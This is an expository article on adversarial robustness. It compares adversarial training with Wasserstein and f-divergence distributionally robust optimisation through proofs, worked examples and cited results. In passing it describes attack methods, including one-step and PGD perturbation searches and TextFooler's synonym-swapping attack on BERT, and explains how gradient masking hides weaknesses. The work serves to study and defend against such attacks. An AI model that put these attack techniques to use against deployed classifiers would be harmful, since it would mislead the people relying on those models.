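# Changing the training distribution instead of perturbing the inputs: distributionally robust optimisation and adversarial loss

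## The adversarial loss, the worst-case distribution and the claimed link

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still see or read it correctly. The standard defence is adversarial training, which generates such inputs as the model learns and trains it to label them correctly. This is slow, and awkward for text. Some researchers have therefore turned to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), hoping to get robust models without generating adversarial examples. DRO is a branch of mathematical optimisation that looks for decisions that work well even under the worst of many possible probability distributions.

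The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value by 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. They explain that tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n input features and weights of average magnitude m, moving each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. This increase grows with the number of features, even though no feature moves by more than ε, and an image has very many features.

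Words can't be adjusted so finely, so attacks on text usually swap them. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) built TextFooler, a program that deletes each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence drops. It then replaces the most influential words with close synonyms until the label changes. The strongest model they attacked was BERT, a pre-trained language model that researchers adapt to tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. On reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, or about three per review.

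### Three training objectives

Ordinary training, adversarial training and DRO each minimise a different quantity:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ERM:}\quad & \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)\\[4pt]
\text{Adversarial loss:}\quad & \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]\\[4pt]
\text{DRO:}\quad & \min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]
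\end{aligned}
$$

In all three, θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each x is an input and y is its correct label. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on that pair and is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the n training samples.

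In the adversarial loss, P₀ is the data distribution and 𝔼 denotes an average over it. The perturbation δ is the change to the input, and the double bars measure its size, which for images is often the largest change to any one pixel. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker is allowed. The maximum in the square brackets is the inner maximisation, the search for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, centred their work on this objective because an adversarial loss close to zero guarantees that no attack within the budget can fool the model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

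In DRO, the ambiguity set 𝒰 is the set of distributions the designer considers possible, and Q is any distribution in it. "Sup" means the highest value over the set, or the limit the values approach if no distribution attains it. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In machine learning, the ambiguity set usually surrounds the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n training samples a weight of 1/n. If the set contains only the empirical distribution, DRO reduces to ERM.

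The adversarial loss takes the maximum inside the average, so each input has its own perturbation and its own budget. DRO takes the maximum outside the average, so there is one worst-case distribution for the whole dataset, and all the samples share one limit on how far that distribution may depart from the data.

### Training on perturbed inputs

No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so adversarial training has to search for it. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moved every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Training on a mixture of clean and perturbed MNIST images of handwritten digits cut one network's error rate on perturbed images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, when ε is large, networks trained on one-step examples overfit to them and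 have no resistance to examples found by a more thorough search.

Their own method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the budget and takes many small steps, repeating the update $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$, where α is the step size and Π moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. An ordinary training step then updates the model's parameters on the perturbed input. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps per image on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a training update with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. In *DSRM*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) timed one pass through the training data of SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, at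 1,142 seconds with PGD and 227 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning. Text adds another difficulty because it is discrete. A small step away from the vector that represents "good" generally arrives at a point that represents no word. Some methods perturb the vectors anyway and never produce a sentence. Others search for real substitute words, which takes longer, and Gao and colleagues cite studies in which the resulting sentences are often ungrammatical or no longer mean the same thing.

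### Two families of ambiguity set

What DRO protects against depends on the ambiguity set, and two ways of drawing it matter for adversarial robustness.

The Wasserstein distance treats distributions as piles of sand. To turn one pile into another, someone has to move sand, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$
W_p(Q,P)=\Big(\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}
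$$

Here γ is a transport plan, which specifies how much mass goes from each point z′ of P to each point z of Q. The function d measures the distance between two points, and the exponent p (1 or more) sets how heavily long moves count. A Wasserstein ambiguity set of radius r contains every distribution within distance r of the reference distribution. Mass can move to points where the training data had none, so the worst distribution in the set can consist largely of new inputs.

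The transport cost is an average over all the mass. With four equally weighted samples and p = 1, three can stay where they are while the fourth moves a distance of 4r, and the cost is still r. A W-infinity bound of r rules this out because it limits the longest move.

An f-divergence compares only the weights that two distributions give to the same outcomes. If the reference distribution gives sample i the weight wᵢ and the new distribution gives it qᵢ, then

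$$
D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i w_i\, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{w_i}\right)
$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so that leaving every weight alone costs nothing. Choosing f(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(s) = (s − 1)² gives the Pearson chi-square divergence. The distance between inputs appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose four training samples have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8, so their ordinary average is 0.6. Within a chi-square radius of 0.12, the worst-case distribution lowers the first three weights from 0.25 to 0.2 and raises the fourth to 0.4, which increases the loss to 0.84 without changing the samples. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, accordingly describe f-divergence DRO as minimising an "adversarially reweighted training loss".

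The Kullback-Leibler and Pearson chi-square divergences are infinite for any distribution that gives weight to a new outcome, so sets defined by them only reweight existing outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues point out that some other f-divergences, including total variation, can remain finite for such distributions, so their sets can include new outcomes. Much of the DRO literature adds a rule that forbids new outcomes, and under that rule every f-divergence set only changes the weights of inputs already present.

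The dispute over DRO as a substitute for adversarial training is about whether the distributions it considers can include inputs outside the training set. Adversarial examples are usually such inputs. Suppose a classifier has a loss of 0.2 on a review and a loss of 3 on the same review with one synonym swapped in. A Wasserstein set can include a distribution that places weight on the altered review, but reweighting the original data, as f-divergence sets do, cannot bring the loss of 3 into the average. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) reports close links between Wasserstein sets and adversarial training, and remarks that f-divergence sets do not seem to have a strong theoretical connection with it. Reweighting could still help indirectly, since training on different weights produces a different model, but showing this would require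 separate evidence about the trained model.

### The claim that adversarial samples are unnecessary

Gao and colleagues at Fudan University and Tencent make the claim most directly in their 2023 paper on distribution shift risk minimisation (DSRM), a training method for text classifiers. They argue that perturbing every input shifts the data distribution by a limited amount, so the worst loss over all shifts within that limit is an upper bound on the adversarial loss. DSRM trains on reweighted clean samples. The resulting models withstood attack better than adversarially trained ones in nearly all of the tests, and Gao and colleagues conclude that adversarial samples are "not necessary for improvement in adversarial robustness".

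That conclusion rests on answers to three separate questions:

- Is there a bound? This is a matter for proof, and the answer depends on the ambiguity set, its radius and the version of the Wasserstein distance.
- Does the algorithm optimise it? Gao and colleagues state their bound for a Wasserstein set, which allows new inputs, whereas their algorithm changes only the weights of existing ones.
- Does the trained model resist attack? Only experiments can settle this, and they have to be strong enough to find the weaknesses that are there.

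Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The bound could be a theorem even if the algorithm minimises something else, and a model trained by reweighting could resist attack for reasons unrelated to the bound. The evidence needed also depends on how the conclusion is worded. One sound experiment would be enough to show that robustness can improve without adversarial samples, but showing that clean samples alone can replace the inner maximisation takes much more.

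### Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack

Experiments in this area mostly report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a particular attack is run on each input to try to change the model's answer. For BERT on film reviews in the TextFooler experiment, these were 86.0% and 11.5%.

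True robustness within a budget is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. An attack tries only some of those perturbations. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack may also miss one that exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as true robustness. The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show how large the gap can be. Their adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the network and budget unchanged, a better search for perturbations lowered its accuracy from 56.1% against the one-step attack to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the one-step attack was designed for speed, not to find the smallest perturbation that works.

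Some models also make the search for adversarial examples harder without becoming more robust. Researchers call this gradient masking. The models' gradients are uninformative, for instance because they are close to zero, so an attack that follows them misses adversarial examples. Wiyatno and colleagues report that several defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 depended on gradient masking, and that other researchers circumvented them shortly after the acceptance decisions.

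TextFooler does not use gradients, but its search is also limited. It replaces one word at a time, considers at most 50 synonyms for each and never revisits a word it has replaced, so it can miss a combination of swaps that would have flipped the label. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper estimate of robustness, but only if everyone agrees on which changes are permitted. If a supposed synonym reverses the meaning of a review, the attack counts as a success even though the model's new label is correct, and the reported accuracy understates the model's robustness.

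## When the two worst cases are equal and when one only bounds the other

The adversarial loss is itself a DRO objective. It equals the worst-case expected loss over a W-infinity ball whose radius is the perturbation budget. For any fixed model θ,

$$
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]\;=\;\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P_0)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]
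$$

The same distance d measures the attacker's changes on the left and the movement of mass on the right. The attacker may move inputs but not change their labels. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) enforces this in the usual way, by giving any move between two labels an infinite cost. Since the two sides are equal for every θ, a model that minimises one also minimises the other.

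If a Wasserstein distance of finite order replaces W-infinity, the worst case over distributions is only an upper bound on the adversarial loss, and the bound can be far too high.

### Proving the equality

The W-infinity distance looks for the transport plan whose longest move is shortest:

$$
W_\infty(Q,P)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma} d(z,z')
$$

The essential supremum (ess sup) is the longest distance any mass travels, ignoring moves with total probability zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) cites a theorem that some plan always attains the infimum. So if Q lies within ε of P₀, some plan turns P₀ into Q without moving any mass further than ε.

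The proof consists of two inequalities. To show that the DRO worst case is at least as high as the adversarial loss, construct one distribution that reaches it:

1. For each labelled input (x, y), let T(x, y) be the point within ε of x where the loss is highest.
2. Move all the mass at (x, y) to (T(x, y), y), and call the resulting distribution Q′.
3. No mass has travelled further than ε, so Q′ lies in the W-infinity ball.
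4. The expected loss under Q′ is exactly the adversarial loss, so the highest expected loss in the ball cannot be lower.

If the loss near x approaches a highest value without reaching it, we can choose T to send x to a nearby point where the loss is within η > 0 of that value. The inequality then holds up to η, and letting η shrink to zero completes the argument.

To show that the DRO worst case is no higher than the adversarial loss, start from an arbitrary distribution in the ball:

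1. Take any Q within ε of P₀, and a plan that moves no mass further than ε.
2. Wherever the plan moves mass from (x, y) to (x′, y), the point x′ is a permitted perturbation of x. The loss at x′ is therefore at most the highest loss within ε of x.
3. Average both quantities over the plan. The average loss at the end points is the expected loss under Q. The average of the highest nearby losses depends only on the starting points, which follow P₀, so it is the adversarial loss.
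4. Every Q in the ball satisfies this inequality, so their supremum does too.

A plan may split the mass at one input between several neighbours, but this does not help the attacker, because an average of losses cannot exceed the largest of them.

Staib and Jegelka gave this result in a short 2017 workshop paper, *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. They used the same map T and covered the converse in one sentence, noting that there is no reason to split mass. Pydi and Jog later gave a full proof with its conditions in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022).

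The equality makes adversarial training a special case of DRO, but solving the DRO problem still requires perturbing the inputs. The worst distribution in the W-infinity ball is the original data with each input moved to its worst neighbour, so finding it means solving the same inner maximisation as before.

### The measurability condition

The left-hand side of the equality is an average, which is defined only for measurable functions. Roughly, a function is measurable if the set of inputs where it exceeds any given value has a definite probability. Even when the loss is measurable, its highest value within ε of x may not be a measurable function of x, because that highest value is taken over uncountably many points.

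Pydi and Jog construct a case in three dimensions. The usual measurable sets are the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by countable operations. Some Borel sets in a flat square have a projection onto one axis that is not Borel. Pydi and Jog take such a set and bend the square into a half-cylinder of radius ε around that axis, so that every point of the set is exactly ε from the axis. A point on the axis is then within ε of the set only if it belongs to the projection. If the bent set is where a classifier makes mistakes, the inputs an attacker can exploit do not form a Borel set.

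They fix this by completing the probability measure, which extends it to a larger family of sets. The equality then holds for any Borel-measurable loss, and more generally for any upper semi-analytic loss. In Euclidean space, Lebesgue measurability is enough. If the loss is also upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never below the limit of values nearby, then a single map like T attains the worst case.

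These conditions exclude few cases that matter in practice. The cross-entropy loss of a network with continuous activation functions is continuous in its input, so it satisfies all of them. For text, if d counts replaced words, the possible sentences form a countable set, and every function on that set is measurable.

Theorists have nonetheless kept working on this difficulty. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) informally sketches both directions of the equality and notes that a rigorous statement needs care. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) addresses the outer minimisation instead, and proves that Borel-measurable optimal classifiers exist for three versions of adversarial training.

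Pydi and Jog also treat two-class problems as a game in which an attacker chooses distributions from the W-infinity balls and a learner chooses any decision region. In Euclidean space the game has an equilibrium, so the lowest possible ordinary error on some pair of perturbed class distributions equals the lowest possible adversarial error. Training on that pair would not guarantee robustness, since a classifier might achieve the lowest ordinary error on it and still be easy to attack.

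### Why a finite order gives only an upper bound

Suppose a plan moves no mass further than ε. The average of the distances raised to the power p is then at most ε to the power p, so the order-p Wasserstein distance is at most ε as well. Every distribution in the W-infinity ball therefore belongs to the order-p ball of the same radius. A supremum over a larger set cannot be lower, which gives

$$
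\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]\;\le\;\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P_0)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\qquad (1\le p<\infty)
$$

Staib and Jegelka proved this for every order. Pydi and Jog gave a corresponding bound for the probability of misclassification in an earlier paper, *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019). Gao and colleagues argue for DSRM's bound in the same way.

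The converse fails because a finite-order ball also contains distributions in which a small amount of mass has moved much further than ε. Increasing p gives long moves more weight, so the balls shrink, and order 1 gives the loosest bound.

If an order-p ball has a radius smaller than ε, it might not contain the W-infinity ball of radius ε, and its worst-case loss may then be lower than the adversarial loss.

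### Ten points on a line

Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" when a number x is above 0. All ten data points are positive and carry equal weight, and the attacker's budget is 0.1. To cause an error, the attacker has to push a point down to 0.

If nine points are at 1 and one is at 0.5, no point can reach 0 with a move of 0.1, so the adversarial error is 0%. An order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 limits only the average distance moved, so the attacker can move some of the mass further than 0.1 and leave the rest in place. The point at 0.5 is closest to 0 and has a mass of 0.1, so moving it there uses 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of the allowed 0.1. The remaining 0.05 is enough to move a mass of 0.05 from 1 to 0, which makes the worst-case error 0.1 + 0.05 = 15%.

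*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* proves that this greedy procedure is optimal. The attacker is solving a fractional knapsack problem. It starts with the errors that use the least of its limited budget and takes only part of the last one if the whole does not fit.

If all ten points are instead at 0.05, each can be moved to 0 within its own budget, so the adversarial error is 100%. The average distance moved is only 0.05, so the order-1 worst case is also 100%.

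For higher orders, the attacker has to keep the average of the distance to the power p within 0.1 to the power p. At order 2, moving a mass m from 0.5 costs 0.25m out of a budget of 0.01, so m is at most 0.04. Repeating the calculation at order 3 gives the remaining row:

| Ambiguity set, radius 0.1 | Nine points at 1, one at 0.5 | Ten points at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 15% | 100% |
| Order 2 | 4% | 100% |
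| Order 3 | 0.8% | 100% |
| W-infinity (adversarial error) | 0% | 100% |

The size of the gap depends on where the data lie relative to the decision boundary. A low worst case is informative, because the adversarial error must be lower still. A worst case of 15% leaves open whether a single adversarial example exists. The right-hand column also illustrates the danger of a small radius: an order-1 ball of radius 0.02 gives 40% for the ten points at 0.05, well below the adversarial error of 100% at a budget of 0.1. (Reweighting alone would give 0% in both arrangements, since the classifier labels all ten points correctly.)

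### One budget shared across all inputs

The distributions that make the bound loose correspond to an attacker with different powers, who can leave some inputs alone and spend their share of the budget on others. Staib and Jegelka make this concrete for a finite training set. When the loss changes at a limited rate, the order-p worst case is approximately the solution of a joint problem:

$$
\max_{x'_1,\dots,x'_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d(x'_i,x_i)^p\le\varepsilon^p
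$$

The approximation arises because the true worst distribution may split a point's mass between two places. The ten-point example shows what splitting can add, although its 0–1 error is not a loss of this kind. An attacker who must move whole points has enough budget to move only the one at 0.5 and reaches 10% error. Splitting lets the attacker also move half the mass of a point at 1, which adds five percentage points.

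Whether this attacker is sensible depends on the application. If no change to any image should be noticeable, a limit on each image is more suitable, because an attacker with a shared budget can make very noticeable changes to a few images. In the ten-point example, some mass moves ten times as far as the per-input limit allows. A shared budget better describes a population that drifts unevenly, or an attacker with fixed total effort.

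Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, measured how much the extra freedom is worth. They attacked leading CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that resist per-input attacks:

| Measure and size of change | Average accuracy, per-input attack | Average accuracy, order-2 shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, 8/255 | 57.66% | 45.46% |
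| Euclidean length, 1/2 | 75.78% | 61.69% |

True robustness may be lower in every cell, and the search was sensitive to the choice of loss function. With two standard losses, the shared-budget attack at 8/255 left average accuracies of 61.32% and 79.00%. Both are above the per-input result, even though the shared budget gives the attacker more freedom and so its worst case must be at least as damaging. The lower figure of 45.46% came from a modified loss that ignores images the network already gets wrong, so the attack uses none of its budget on them.

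The larger ball may help on new data. Adversarial training makes a model robust around its training inputs, but this alone guarantees nothing about test inputs. Staib and Jegelka point out that if the true distribution lies within ε₁ of the training sample, its adversarial loss at budget ε₂ is no higher than the worst-case loss over the ball of radius ε₁ + ε₂ around the sample. This follows from the triangle inequality.

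For images, however, ε₁ may be very large. The general bound that Bai and colleagues cite shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n) for N samples with n features. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so that factor is about 0.996, and the bound is less than half a percent smaller than it would be with a single image. Bai and colleagues mention later work that avoids this dependence on dimension under extra assumptions about the loss and the data.

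### What happens when a model trains against the looser worst case

The order-p worst case is an upper bound on the adversarial loss, so a model that makes the former low also keeps the latter low. But the model that minimises the upper bound does not necessarily minimise the adversarial loss, and the difference can help or hurt.

The order-1 worst case can help choose between classifiers when many already have zero adversarial error. Suppose half the data are positive points at 1, the other half are negative points at −1, and the classifier predicts "positive" above a threshold t. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, every threshold between −0.9 and 0.9 has zero adversarial error, so minimising that error doesn't favour any of them. At radius 0.1, the order-1 worst-case error is 10% for t = 0 and 20% for t = 0.5. Minimising it selects the midpoint, t = 0, which keeps both groups as far from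 the boundary as possible.

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* proves a general version for finite datasets. At a small enough radius, the solution to the order-1 problem is the classifier that, among those with the fewest clean errors, has the largest margin on the points it classifies correctly. At larger radii, the optimal classifier maximises the average distance to misclassification over the most vulnerable fraction of the data.

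The same pressure can make training too conservative. Linear regression shows this exactly, thanks to a formula from Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*. For squared loss and an order-2 ball measured in Euclidean distance, the worst-case error of a linear model θ is

$$
\Big(\sqrt{\text{clean error}}+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2\Big)^2
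$$

Large coefficients therefore carry a penalty. Suppose the data follow a linear rule θ₀ of length 1 with independent standard normal features and noise of variance 1, and let ε be 0.6. Shrinking the coefficients to cθ₀ raises the clean error to 1 + (1 − c)² but reduces the attacker's leverage. The per-input adversarial loss is the average of (|r| + ε‖θ‖)², where r is the model's error on an unperturbed input. Three choices of c give:

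| Model | Clean error | Adversarial loss | Order-2 worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀, which minimises clean error | 1.00 | 2.32 | 2.56 |
| 0.40 θ₀, which minimises adversarial loss | 1.36 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| 0.25 θ₀, which minimises the order-2 worst case | 1.56 | 1.88 | 1.96 |

Training against the order-2 ball shrinks the coefficients more than the per-input attacker warrants. The resulting model has noticeably higher clean error and slightly higher adversarial loss than 0.40 θ₀, but it is still much more robust than θ₀.

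There is less evidence for neural networks. Staib and Jegelka trained small networks on MNIST and tested them against a 15-step gradient attack of varying strength. Ordinary training did worst. Their multi-step order-2 method did better than their one-step version, but adversarial training with a multi-step per-input attack did best. Staib and Jegelka suggest their algorithm may not have reached the optimum, or that a model defending against the stronger attacker "tolerates more pointwise loss". The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. When they raised the order from 2 to 7, their one-step method behaved increasingly like one-step adversarial training, as the theory predicts.

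### Clean error against worst-case error

In the regression example, lowering the order-2 worst case from 2.56 to 1.96 raises the clean error from 1.00 to 1.56. Mehrabi and colleagues asked whether such a trade-off would remain with unlimited data and computing power. They studied an order-2 attacker in three settings and found one in each, though not under all conditions.

In linear regression, the range of optimal compromises widens as the attacker's budget grows. Earlier work found similar trade-offs for per-input attacks.

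Mehrabi and colleagues' classification setting has two Gaussian clouds of points, centred at μ and −μ, which a linear classifier has to separate. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and the attacker's changes have a limited Euclidean length, there is no trade-off between clean error and worst-case error, because pointing the classifier along μ minimises both. A trade-off appears when the changes are measured in other ways, such as by the largest change to any feature. The exact shape of the trade-off curves is less certain, because the paper derives them by treating the 0–1 loss as convex in the model's parameters, which it is not. The method could therefore miss some of the best compromises. The result for Euclidean length does not depend on that step.

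The third setting is a two-layer network that has a random, fixed first layer and learns a random quadratic function of ten inputs. Widening the network from 250 to 1,000 units reduced both errors but did not shorten the trade-off curve. These calculations use an approximation that is accurate only for small budgets.

A trade-off need not be large when the attacks are small. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, studied per-input attacks on methods that estimate a smooth function without assuming a particular formula for it. The best achievable adversarial error is of the order of the usual estimation error plus a term that grows with the size of the attack. Below a critical attack size, the usual error dominates, and their estimator achieves the best possible rate with its standard settings. This critical size falls towards zero as the sample grows,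 so an attack that is negligible in a small sample can become the main source of error in a larger one.

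## How the Wasserstein problem is solved: perturbed inputs or a gradient penalty

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, so no algorithm can check them one by one. A duality theorem gives the exact worst case by turning the problem into a separate search around each training input. This search closely resembles the inner maximisation of adversarial training. For small balls, a penalty on the gradient of the loss can approximate the worst case without perturbing the inputs.

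### A price on moving inputs

For a fixed model θ and n training samples with empirical distribution P̂, the duality formula is

$$
\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{x'}\big[L(\theta,x',y_i)-\lambda\,d(x',x_i)^p\big]\Big\}
$$

The number λ is the penalty per unit of transport cost, which is the distance an input moves raised to the power p. The attacker may move an input xᵢ to any point x′, and the supremum is the highest achievable value of the loss at x′ minus λ times the transport cost. The formula averages these suprema over the inputs and adds λε^p, the penalty for the whole transport budget. This total is then minimised over λ.

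No value of the multiplier λ can give a total below the true worst case. Take any distribution Q in the ball, and let the penalty for moving a point be λ times the distance moved to the power p. Split the expected loss under Q into two parts: the average of the loss minus the penalty, and the average penalty. The first part cannot exceed the average of the suprema. The second is at most λε^p, because Q lies in the ball. The harder half of the theorem shows that the best λ makes the total equal the worst case. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, state it for losses that grow no faster than the distance to the power p. If the loss grows faster than that, the worst case is infinite.

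The ten points on a line show how λ works. Nine points are at 1 and one is at 0.5, each error counts as a loss of 1, and the ball has order 1 and radius 0.1. The penalty for moving a point to 0 is λ if it starts at 1 and 0.5λ if it starts at 0.5. When λ = 1, the total is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15, which matches the 15% found earlier. The total is higher when λ is 0.5 (0.575) or 2 (0.20). At the best value, λ = 1, the attacker neither gains nor loses by moving a point from 1 to 0, so the worst distribution can have half of one such point's mass at 0 and the other half still at 1.

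The right-hand side of the formula replaces the unknown distribution Q with a separate search over perturbed inputs for each training sample. Adversarial training runs the same kind of search, but it sets a fixed limit on distance, whereas the formula penalises distance.

### Training at a fixed price

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, built a training method on this formula, which they call WRM. Because the exact problem is intractable for deep networks at an arbitrary radius, they fix the price and let the radius follow from it. Their transport cost is the squared Euclidean distance, which corresponds to order 2. Each training step has three parts:

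1. Draw a training sample (x, y) and start the search at x.
2. Take gradient ascent steps on L(θ, x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖², 15 of them in the main experiments. The charge pulls x′ back towards x, so the method needs no projection.
3. Update θ with an ordinary gradient step on the loss at the x′ that the search reached.

The average squared distance between x and x′ then gives the squared radius that the model has trained against. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed penalty may be optimal for some radius but is not guaranteed to be even close to optimal for the radius a designer wants.

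The ascent in the second part could stop at a minor peak and miss the worst perturbation. This cannot happen if the loss is smooth enough relative to λ. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most K per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most K, and subtracting the charge adds a downward curvature of at least λ. If λ is greater than K, the loss minus the charge is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent approaches it quickly. Networks with ReLU activations have kinks, so they fail this condition, and finding their worst perturbation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as the ELU.

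The same searches yield a certificate, since every price gives an upper bound. Write φ for the supremum in the duality formula. With high probability,

$$
\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,P_0)^2\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;\le\;\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(\theta,x_i,y_i)+e_n
$$

where P₀ is the true data distribution and eₙ allows for the finite sample. The bound holds at every radius and is tightest at the one the model trained against. Sinha and colleagues warn that eₙ may be too large for practical use in deep networks, and they leave it out of their plots. Applying the duality formula directly to a test set removes eₙ and bounds the adversarial loss on those particular inputs at a budget of √ρ. Both versions need the concavity condition. If the search misses the highest peak, the calculated value may be lower than the true worst case, and then it certifies nothing.

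The certificate limits the loss, which is only loosely related to accuracy. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that worst-case cross-entropy can rank two models in the opposite order to their robust accuracy, for every Wasserstein order including W-infinity. For example, suppose no permitted perturbation changes the probabilities that two models give in a two-class problem. Model A gives the correct label 51% on every input, so its accuracy is 100% and its average loss is 0.67. Model B gives the correct label 49% on nine-tenths of the inputs and 99.9% on the rest. Its accuracy is only 10%, but its average loss is lower, at 0.64. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks for which the two measures gave opposite rankings under their attacks. A very low certified loss does still guarantee high accuracy, because every misclassified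 input has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. A certified loss of 0.07, for instance, guarantees an error rate of about 10% or less.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a penalty on perturbations large enough to make the inner maximisation concave for 98% of the training images. All the models had at least 99% accuracy on clean images. Under PGD attacks, WRM made fewer errors than ordinary training and three forms of adversarial training with matched perturbation budgets. When they halved the penalty to train against larger perturbations, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images and the differences between the methods became less clear. Adversarial training that limited the largest pixel change withstood large attacks better than WRM did. Like other forms of adversarial training, WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

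They also applied the idea to a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright, by perturbing the states the controller learned from. When gravity was much stronger than in training, the robust controller lasted 398.5 of a possible 400 steps on average, and the ordinary controller lasted 189.8.

Later tests on images were less favourable to WRM. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, obtained similar MNIST results with Sinha's network but much worse ones with a larger network. With the larger network, WRM's clean accuracy was 91.8% and its accuracy under PGD was 27.1%, against 99.4% and 94.0% for PGD training. On CIFAR-10, a low penalty on moving the inputs raised WRM's accuracy under PGD to 47.5%, slightly above the 46.0% of PGD training, but clean accuracy was only 71.6%, against 86.4%. Bui and colleagues limited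 the largest change to any pixel, whereas Sinha and colleagues designed WRM around Euclidean distance, so the comparison may put WRM at a disadvantage.

### Letting the price adapt

Bui and colleagues kept the penalty on perturbations but let training adjust its weight. After each batch, the weight falls if the unweighted penalty averaged less than ε and rises if it averaged more. The whole batch thus influences how far each input can move, which a fixed weight does not allow. They also replaced the hard limit at ε with a penalty that grows more steeply beyond it, so a perturbation can go slightly over.

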